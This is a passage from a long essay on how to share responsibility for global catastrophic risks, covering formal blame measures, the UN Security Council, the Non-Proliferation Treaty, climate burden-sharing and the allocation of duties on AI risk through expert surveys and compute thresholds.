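The shares also don't show who should pay. If C's list costs ten times as much as A's inspections and A is rich, A could owe C money as well as having to do its own part. Calculating the shares also requires estimating how much every possible group would reduce the risk. Three agents can form seven groups, but nine can form 511 and twenty can form more than a million, and most of the estimates would be guesses.

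The Shapley value doesn't immediately solve the problem of the porch. It gives each person 1/2, because the two loads broke the porch together but neither would have alone. The size of each load matters if we count contributions to the risk of collapse instead of to the collapse itself. Suppose nobody knew how strong the porch was, and any strength up to 1,000 pounds was equally likely. The first load alone would then have had a 90% chance of breaking it and the second a 10% chance, so the shares would be 0.9 and 0.1. This is closer to the position of countries whose emissions might push the climate past a threshold that nobody can locate.

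### Combining contribution and capacity

A, B and C's shares depend on what each could do about the risk, and ignore who created it. Anyone who thinks that both contribution and capacity matter needs a way to combine them. The simplest is a weighted sum:

agent's share = w × its share of contribution + (1 − w) × its share of capacity

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 only contribution counts, and at 0 only capacity does.

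In *Greenhouse Development Rights*, Baer, Fieldman and colleagues (2008) proposed a scheme of this kind for dividing the costs of climate policy. *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, a longer report on the scheme, measures contribution by carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990 and capacity by income. It leaves out each person's first $7,500 of annual income and the emissions that go with it. Its main calculation gives contribution and capacity equal weight, though the report acknowledges that there is no single correct way to combine them.

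Exempting people instead of countries makes a large difference. In the report's example, two countries each have a million inhabitants and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns $5,000, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland, 99% of people earn $1,000 and the rest earn $401,000, so its capacity is about $3.9 billion a year.

To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose countries X, Y and Z caused 60%, 30% and 10% of a problem, and have 80%, 15% and 5% of the capacity to pay for solving it.

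| Weight on contribution | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 26.25 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 |

The countries rank in the same order whatever the weights, because X has the largest share of both quantities and Z the smallest. But if the bill were $100 billion, Y would pay anywhere from $15 billion to $30 billion depending on the weights, so its government would have good reason to argue about them.

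Some real countries change places as the weights change. In the report's figures for 2010, Brazil has 1.1% of the world's responsibility and 2.3% of its capacity, while Mexico has 1.4% and 1.8%. Brazil owes slightly more at equal weights, but Mexico owes more once responsibility has more than about five-eighths of the weight. The United States has the largest share of any country at every weight, with 36.4% of responsibility and 29.7% of capacity.

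The choice of data can matter as much as the weights. The scheme's first edition, in 2007, gave China 7.0% of the total. Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), announcing the second edition, gives 5.5% for 2010, rising to 10.4% in 2020 and about 15% in 2030 as China's economy and emissions grow. Between the editions, the World Bank sharply lowered its estimates of incomes in poor countries, and the project changed its formula, income threshold and projections.

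A weighted sum also lets capacity and contribution offset each other, which is not always sensible. With equal weights, a bankrupt laboratory that had created a risk single-handedly would owe half the cost of removing it. Caney's fixed order would pass the laboratory's bill to the wealthy. *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin, 2019) makes capacity the main principle and allows responsibility to justify departures from it in special cases. Neither approach needs a value for w, but someone must still judge when a contributor is too poor to pay, in Caney's approach, or when a case is special enough, in McLaughlin's.

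### From shares to blame

Suppose that A, B and C all failed to introduce their safeguards, and an epidemic followed. A's share was 5.5 points out of 9, but A would not necessarily deserve 61% of the blame.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) set three conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person must have chosen autonomously, the choice must have been a causal factor in the outcome, and the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. If a court had forbidden A to inspect laboratories, A would fail the third condition and bear no responsibility for the missing inspections, however much they would have reduced the risk. Braham and van Hees also assume that people know what every combination of actions would lead to, though not what the others will do. This simplification is reasonable for herders sharing a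 pasture, but hardly for the first company to sell a new biological technology.

Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance by defining blame separately from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should have expected to have, given its prior beliefs. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The man with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

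One can adjust the shares of A and B in the same way. Suppose A thought there was only a 10% chance that the safeguards would do any good, while B knew exactly what they could do. By its own estimate, A gave up an expected 0.55 points, while B gave up 2.5. B then looks worse, although A could have done more. But if A was so doubtful only because it had never read its own scientists' reports, the relevant beliefs are the ones it ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who doesn't know a drug's well-documented side effects.

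Cost can also excuse an agent. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with a hundred fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his restraint would make no difference, and a measure applied to one person at a time assigns blame to almost nobody. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. For each alternative open to it, they multiply the amount by which that alternative would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by 1 − (extra cost)/N, where a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The highest result is the group's blame, which they divide among the members with the Shapley value.

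Their main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven think the bill should pass, but five vote against it for other reasons, such as their constituents' opinions. Members could have pressed one another to vote for it, at some cost. A member who voted against the bill has a blameworthiness of 0.073 if the cost of changing her vote was 2,000, and 0.120 if it was only 500. A member who voted for the bill still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have helped to press the others. In the terms used earlier, she met her first-order responsibility but not her second-order one.

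Friedenberg and Halpern choose the Shapley value because it is the only method that satisfies three axioms. The method must distribute all of the group's blame, must ignore the agents' names, and must not reduce an agent's share when that agent adds more to the blame of every group. They mention that the philosopher David Cooper would probably object, since he compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew. No ingredient has a definite share of the flavour, and some of a group's blame may likewise belong to the group alone.

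Part of a risk may be nobody's fault. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Their responsibility scores are 0.64 and 0.24, so the car better able to stop bears more responsibility for the same behaviour. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it. Similarly, the three safeguards would still have left a 6% risk of an epidemic. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

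None of these measures takes full account of intention. If B had skipped the screening because it hoped for an epidemic, its share would still be 2.5. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this gap when they discuss Truman. They have no doubt he was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think judging whether he acted wrongly also requires looking at his alternatives and their likely results.

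A deeper question is whether causation comes in degrees at all. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, think it does. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and derive a measure of causal contribution related to the Banzhaf index. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that other things that come in degrees can explain why people talk as if causation does, and that no single quantity could serve as the degree of causation. If they are right, that would help explain why the indices disagree so much.

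### When to prefer a ranking

A ranking is safer than a percentage when reasonable changes of method alter the agents' amounts but not their order. One can sometimes check the order without choosing an index. In the epidemic example, A adds more than B whether or not C has joined, and B adds more than C whether or not A has. Any method that averages these additions in the same way for every agent will therefore put A first and C last. A permanent member of the Security Council is at least as useful to any group as an elected member, so all three indices rank it higher, although the ratio of its score to an elected member's ranges from 2.5 to 105.

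Rankings can be sensitive to the weights too. If a modest change in the weights reverses the order of Brazil and Mexico, saying that Brazil owes more is misleading, and it is much better to say that they owe about the same. A ranking also hides the size of the gaps, since the party ranked first could have a share of 51% or 99%. That matters little to a campaigner deciding whom to press first, but a treasury needs to know how much to pay.

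Percentages are unavoidable when there is a cost to divide. They work best when the parties have agreed on a formula and can measure its inputs, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or dollars of income. Until they agree, publishing a range for each party's share, such as 15% to 30%, with the assumptions behind each end, is more honest than publishing a single figure. For an engineered epidemic or a nuclear war, the inputs include probabilities that experts can only guess, so even a range may seem too precise.

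## Dividing the work among states

Governments have mostly divided the work of preventing catastrophes by bargaining, and have seldom used formulas. In the most important bargains, a few powerful states accepted special duties and got something in return. One exception is the United Nations peacekeeping budget, which is divided by formula. The General Assembly charges the five permanent members of the Security Council more than their ordinary rate, citing their special responsibilities for peace, and uses the extra to fund discounts for poorer countries. The United States owes 22% of the regular UN budget but about 26% of the peacekeeping budget. Congress has usually refused to pay more than 25% of the peacekeeping budget.

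### Great powers as managers

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the classic account of why powerful states have special duties in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull thought that without a world government, order among states depends partly on the great powers. They manage relations with one another by preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars. They also use their superiority over weaker states, for instance by respecting each other's spheres of influence. This kind of order can be very unjust. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the United States stayed out, which reduced the risk of a world war but left the Hungarians under Soviet control.

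Bull thought that a state is a great power only if it is strong and both its own leaders and other states regard it as having special rights and duties. He therefore denied that Nazi Germany was, properly speaking, a great power, although it had one of the strongest armies in the world.

By 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the relaxation of tension between the superpowers was over. In his article *The Great Irresponsibles?*, Bull charged that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was behaving like a responsible manager of international society. On his theory, a great power that neglects its duties also weakens its claim to special rights.

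### The Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security, and all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. China, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) received permanent seats and a veto. In June 1945, the governments that sponsored the Charter defended the veto by arguing that the permanent members would bear the main responsibility for keeping the peace, so nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. Many smaller states disliked the veto, and Australia led an attempt to limit it, but they gave in because the great powers would not have joined without it.

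Permanent seats on the UN Security Council went roughly to the states with the most capacity, the main victors of the Second World War. But the Charter lists these states by name and does not require them to maintain their power or meet a standard of conduct to keep their seats. When the General Assembly elects the other members, it is supposed to consider what each candidate has contributed to peace.

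Another weakness of the bargain is that the Council as a whole has the duty to keep the peace, but each permanent member has its own veto. When one of them blocks a resolution, it is acting within its rights, and the failure to meet the duty is the Council's.

The Council has used its powers well at times. In 2004 it exercised second-order responsibility on a very large scale by requiring every state to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It has done much less about the weapons of its own permanent members. Article 26 of the Charter requires the Council to draw up plans for a system to regulate armaments, with help from the permanent members' military chiefs, but the Council has never produced such a system.

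In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, the General Assembly decided to hold a debate after every veto. The debate puts pressure on the vetoing state to explain itself but does not overturn the veto.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they committed themselves, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the UN, without saying how. They also stressed the immunity of state officials and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the scathing *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) complains that nearly every commitment protects the three from accountability, repeats an old promise or concerns fuel. The presidents did leave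 out the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament under Article VI. The non-nuclear states also gained a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five states that qualify are also the permanent members of the Security Council.

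Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or limit on warheads. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted this duty in a 1996 advisory opinion, which did not bind any government. The General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges split seven to seven, and with the president's casting vote the Court held that using the weapons would generally break the law of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must both pursue negotiations on disarmament and bring them to a conclusion.

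No state can fulfil a duty to conclude negotiations on its own. Each state can still make serious offers, respond to other states' offers and avoid steps that make an agreement harder to reach.

By that standard, none of the three largest nuclear powers did well in 2026. Before the US–Russian treaty New START expired in February, Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, which has declined to join three-way talks. Russia's offer looks less generous given that it had suspended its participation in New START in 2023, including data exchanges and inspections. By December the US was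 still not negotiating with Russia or China. Strategic arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the General Assembly pointed out in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

The governments also disagree about who should go first. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes an exchange at the conference in New York that spring. The American delegate criticised China for building up its forces and noted that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI. The Chinese delegate accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of trying to shift onto others its "special and primary responsibilities" as the owner of the largest arsenal. (Most estimates put Russia's slightly ahead.) Each government chose the measure that made the other look worse, with China emphasising the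 size of the American arsenal and the United States emphasising the growth of China's.

The states with the most warheads could have a duty to make the deepest cuts, while a state with a small but growing arsenal could have a duty to stop expanding it. The Arms Control Association proposes something similar. Under its proposal, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would freeze the size of their forces, and the United States and Russia would return to talks on a successor to New START.

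For the third time in a row, the conference ended without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a paragraph about Iran, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". The draft would also have required the five to discuss their national reports in person at the next conference, which might have made them a little more accountable. The conference president then sought agreement only on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

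In Shenzhen the three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Arms Control Association points out that in 2022 all five nuclear-weapon states said the same about nuclear war, and also said they wanted to work towards a world without nuclear weapons.

The non-nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain much better. A few have cheated or come under suspicion, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. The record of the nuclear-weapon states is harder to judge, because the United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, doubts that Article VI was the reason. The two governments may just have wanted to save money and stabilise their relations. If a sense of duty had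 motivated them, one would expect some progress even when disarmament was no longer convenient, but there has been very little in the past fifteen years.

### Climate law

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment, meaning that all of them had to act but some had to do more than others. The Rio Declaration bases this difference on countries' unequal contributions to the damage, and also mentions the money and technology that rich countries command. It doesn't specify how much weight each reason should have. American negotiators stated on the record that the United States was not accepting any liability.

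The climate convention signed at the summit applied the principle through two lists of countries. One list named the industrial countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions. A shorter one named the richer countries among them, which also had to help pay for measures in the developing world. Developing countries accepted general duties to act, but how much they had to do would depend on how much help they received.

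The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for a list of industrialized countries. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped this strict division. Every state now sets its own emissions target, although developed countries should still lead and must provide finance. This change brought in nearly every government, but nothing ensures that the targets together will cut emissions enough.

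*Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* (2011) argues that cutting emissions and paying for adaptation should follow different rules. A state's emissions limit is its fair share of the atmosphere, so it shouldn't change because other states exceed theirs. But the cost of adaptation, such as building sea walls, grows when states exceed their limits, and the states at fault should pay for it. If a country had to cut 100 million tonnes and managed only 60, it would still have to cut the other 40 and would also have to pay more towards flood defences abroad. It could not make up for the shortfall by building sea walls along its own coast, because the extra emissions would harm people elsewhere. The climate agreements did not tie adaptation payments to missed emissions limits, largely because rich countries would accept only voluntary contributions to adaptation.

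In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously on every point, including that states can be legally accountable for their emissions (Carbon Brief, *ICJ*, 2025). According to the American Society of International Law, parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence, in line with their differentiated responsibilities and capabilities. Due diligence means making the effort reasonably expected of a state in that position, so a plan that was good enough for Malawi might breach Germany's duty. The Court also used the Rio principle to guide its interpretation of other legal duties, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025).

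The Court also observed that a country's status as "developing" isn't permanent, since it depends on the country's current circumstances. And it held that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate even if they belong to none of the treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026 and no longer has to follow its procedures, but in the Court's view it still has this duty.

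States have partly honoured the climate bargain. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990. Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and reached that figure two years late.

The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended without its main political agreement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and they say many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, also describes widening rifts over fossil fuels and finance. The Europeans were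 insisting on the obligations all states share, while developing countries were insisting on the additional obligations of rich states, and both claims go back to Rio.

### Who grants a special role

In *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) examine how states acquire special responsibilities, mainly through the example of the United States. They argue that strength alone can't explain why a state takes on such a responsibility or why others let it. Other states' acceptance turns strength into recognised authority, so a state can have a well-defined role in one field and almost none in another. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out American duties, but it is no longer clear that anyone is responsible for managing the global financial system, which the United States once held together.

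If other states grant a special role by accepting it, they should be able to withdraw it by ceasing to accept it. Sometimes they can, as when the other members of the G8, a club of leading economies, excluded Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. Russia's permanent seat on the Security Council is far more secure, because removing it would require amending the Charter, and any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can block an amendment. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also block an amendment to the NPT.

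By contrast, countries have a reason to stay off the climate lists, because being on them costs money. A country can't be added to a list or moved between lists without its approval. Turkey was originally on the list of countries that had to pay. It objected, and joined the convention only in 2004, after the other parties had removed it from that list. So states have been able to keep or avoid a status depending on whether they wanted it.

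The non-nuclear states had a chance to renegotiate the NPT in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended and its parties had to decide how long to extend it. They could have chosen a short extension and made the next one depend on disarmament. Instead they extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not come into force.

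Bukovansky and colleagues also argue that special responsibilities *ought* to go to the states and other agents most able to help the people most vulnerable to a global risk, which is close to Goodin's view. Acceptance matters less to this argument. Their reasons why the United States should act on climate change, mainly its past emissions and its wealth, would still apply if other governments stopped looking to the country for leadership. Other states can therefore take away a great power's privileges without releasing it from its duties. Russia, for example, still has a duty to prevent an accidental launch of its missiles even though it lost its place in the G8.

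### Objections to special duties

The Charter bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent veto for five of them. Extra duties don't conflict with equality in the way this privilege does. Charging China more for peacekeeping doesn't give it authority over any other country, but the veto lets it stop the Security Council from acting on another country's behalf. Walt notes that governments also use talk of special responsibilities to exempt themselves from rules that weaker states have to follow. A state's claim to a special duty deserves more trust when the duty places a burden on that state and doesn't exempt it from any rules.

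Another objection is that lists of powerful states go out of date. India has the world's largest population and a nuclear arsenal, but no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. They and North Korea, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, are outside the group to which the treaty assigns special disarmament duties. Qatar and Singapore are richer per person than most countries on the climate convention's list of industrial countries, but they are not on it.

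A formula such as Greenhouse Development Rights could solve this problem for the climate, because it adjusts countries' shares automatically. Updating the NPT's list in the same way would be a bad idea, because a state could then gain recognition as a nuclear power by building a bomb. The 1967 cut-off is arbitrary, but it denies newcomers that reward. It would be better to extend the duty to disarm to all nine nuclear-armed states without giving the four outside the list any new status.

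Bull's charge is the most damaging, since great powers often accept the status and neglect the duty. Walt expects this, because leaders win support by looking after their own citizens. He thinks great powers will cooperate mainly when they see that it serves their own interests. His prediction may well be correct, but it doesn't show that they owe nothing. It suggests that the bargains were badly designed. The permanent members received their veto and the NPT recognised the five nuclear-weapon states from the start, but the duties that came with these privileges had no deadline. A better bargain would have made the privileges lapse if the states didn't meet their duties.

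Giving every state the same duties would not solve the problem, because it would largely exempt the states that matter most. If each of 190 countries had to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 million tonnes a year, some small countries would have to cut more than they emit, while China would have to cut less than 0.1% of its emissions. Even if every country could comply, the world's fossil emissions would fall by only about 5%. Similarly, a rule that no state may acquire nuclear weapons from now on would require nothing of the nine that already have them.

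Equal percentage cuts would be less absurd, but a country where many homes have no electricity would have to cut by the same proportion as the United States. So there is a good case for unequal duties, but a much weaker one for the veto or for a permanent list of privileged states.

### What weaker states owe

States with little power still have duties, and some have achieved a lot. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began the campaign at the UN that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, Ireland spoke for a group of six countries that criticised the nuclear-weapon states for being too inflexible.

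Ireland has also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons, among other things. The treaty came into force in 2021, and by late 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The parties' first-order duty is to have no part in nuclear weapons themselves, for instance by refusing to let other states station them on their territory. The treaty also gives them a second-order duty to encourage other states to join.

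Weak states can still contribute to nuclear risk. Several Western European countries without nuclear weapons host American ones or rely on them for protection, and at the 2026 conference some of their governments worked hard to defend these arrangements. These countries help create the risk, and they benefit if deterrence works, so they owe more than Ireland does. They also have more leverage, because the United States needs their permission to keep the weapons there.

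Britain, France and the United States announced in 2017 that they would never join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, arguing that it ignored the threats that make deterrence necessary. The ban has not removed any warheads so far, but states without warheads can only be expected to make a reasonable effort to influence those that have them. The ban is also probably the closest these states have come to withdrawing their acceptance of the nuclear powers' special role, because it makes no exceptions, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty tolerates five nuclear arsenals until their owners negotiate them away.

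The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told the delegates that nobody can responsibly manage "a genocidal capability". In Bull's account, the great powers are supposed to manage that capability responsibly. If Parke is right, they can never fully meet their responsibilities while they keep the weapons, but somebody has to prevent accidents until the weapons are gone.

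The conference also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help the victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Under the treaty, the country where victims live has the first duty to help them. One such country is Kiribati, a small Pacific state where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons. The treaty also makes states that have used or tested the weapons responsible for helping the countries they harmed, as the contribution principle would require, but none of those states has joined it.

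## Dividing the work on AI risk

No treaty gives specific states or companies special duties for advanced AI, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives specific states such duties for nuclear weapons. A few laws and developers' promises assign some of the work on AI risk. Researchers have also asked specialists who should do it.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and for most questions the experts rated only the risks they knew about.

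For each risk, the experts scored seven groups from 1 to 5 on how responsible each was for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far a group should lead the effort), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm).

Companies that build general-purpose AI had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, a single group in the study, had median scores of 4 or 5 for most risks. People affected by AI systems that others use, such as job applicants screened by an algorithm, mostly scored 2 or 3. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, also scored fairly low.

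The experts also rated how vulnerable the same groups were, and the order nearly reversed. Users and affected people scored 4 or 5 for almost every risk, developers typically 3 or 4, and infrastructure providers mostly 2. Saeri and colleagues worry about this gap because a company that suffers little of the harm has less reason to prevent it. But the gap doesn't mean the experts divided responsibility badly. On Goodin's view, a company has duties to people because they are vulnerable to its choices. Air passengers are also more vulnerable to a crash than the aircraft's manufacturer, but mandatory standards and liability give the manufacturer strong reasons to be careful, and AI has few equivalents so far.

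One of the 24 risks was power centralization, meaning that AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of those who control it. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often. The study's definition of a catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the 18% is not the probability of a world dictatorship.

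One expert said this risk is hard to reduce because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". The experts therefore gave the most responsibility to developers and governments, the two groups most likely to end up with too much power.

### What a survey can show about duty

The experts probably know better than most people which companies could fix which problems, but it is much less clear that they know better who should fix them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility were largely about values, and that more data would not settle them.

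The study's definition also makes the scores hard to interpret because it combines causal influence, capability and obligation. The contribution principle uses causal influence to help work out obligation, while the capacity principle uses capability. Suppose two experts agree that a chip maker could do a lot about a risk but contributes little to it. One might give it a 5 based on capability, and the other a 2 based on contribution. The study used only one score, so it can't distinguish this moral disagreement from a disagreement about what chip makers can do.

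The panel was also unrepresentative in ways that could matter. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and only two people were from Africa. Among those who named an employer, 4% worked for a frontier AI company and 5% for a government. The panel assigned most of the work to developers and governments, but most of its members worked for neither. That doesn't make them wrong, but a panel with more company employees might have scored things differently.

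The experts' reasons are more useful than their scores because a reader can test them. One expert thought users should bear more responsibility than developers for discriminatory results, arguing that if we blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut off their access, which a knife maker can't do. The comparison works better for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, although the developer still decides whether to publish it.

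### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They examined the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to help search 539 annual reports and other documents, and people reviewed its classifications.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. None of the top 100 mentioned power centralization or the danger of a race between developers, although the experts had rated both among the five most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals or values.

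Annual reports mainly warn investors about things that could cost the company money, such as discrimination, which can lead to lawsuits. A company's growing power over everyone else is a danger to the public, but its shareholders may regard it as good news, so there is little reason to expect the company to list it voluntarily among its business risks.

The percentages for developers are based on only 13 companies, so each one accounts for almost eight percentage points. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss misalignment often, so the 15% probably understates how much frontier developers as a whole discuss it. Companies may also be acting on risks they don't mention, since 71 of the top 100 described some measure against AI risks but rarely said which risk it addressed.

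Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on AI risks in three tiers. Every company would report on a common core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, then on the risks its industry is vulnerable to, and then on those its role makes it responsible for. A bank that uses AI, for example, would report on cyberattacks, fraud and failures that arise when AI agents interact. Only the third tier would make a company consider dangers to other people that it is in a position to reduce.

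Reporting requirements can change what companies do. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But nobody has a unit for measuring misalignment that is comparable to tonnes of emissions.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful developers need a way to identify them. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds spare smaller developers from costly rules and let regulators concentrate on fewer companies. It also warns that most risks increase gradually,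 whereas a threshold can put two nearly identical models under different rules.

| Law | Whom it covers | Extra duties for the most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | If a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. |
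| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same framework, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

California's two thresholds roughly correspond to the climate ethics principles of contribution and capacity. Compute roughly measures how much risk a developer creates, and revenue roughly measures how much it can afford to do about that risk. Page suggested using capacity to determine which countries pay and contribution to set their shares. California reverses this order, using compute to determine which developers are covered and revenue to determine which of them have to do more.

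The revenue test makes sense for duties that mainly cost money, but less sense for basic precautions. A start-up with revenue of $20 million that trains a model above the compute threshold has to report critical safety incidents but doesn't have to publish a plan for preventing them. As with the poor nuclear-armed state, someone else could help pay for the precaution.

### How well compute measures power

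A fixed threshold can gradually cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Many of these would be ordinary by then, and regulators might lack the staff to examine them all.

A compute threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it looked as if the next generation would soon cross that threshold. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of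 the models below the threshold advanced the frontier.

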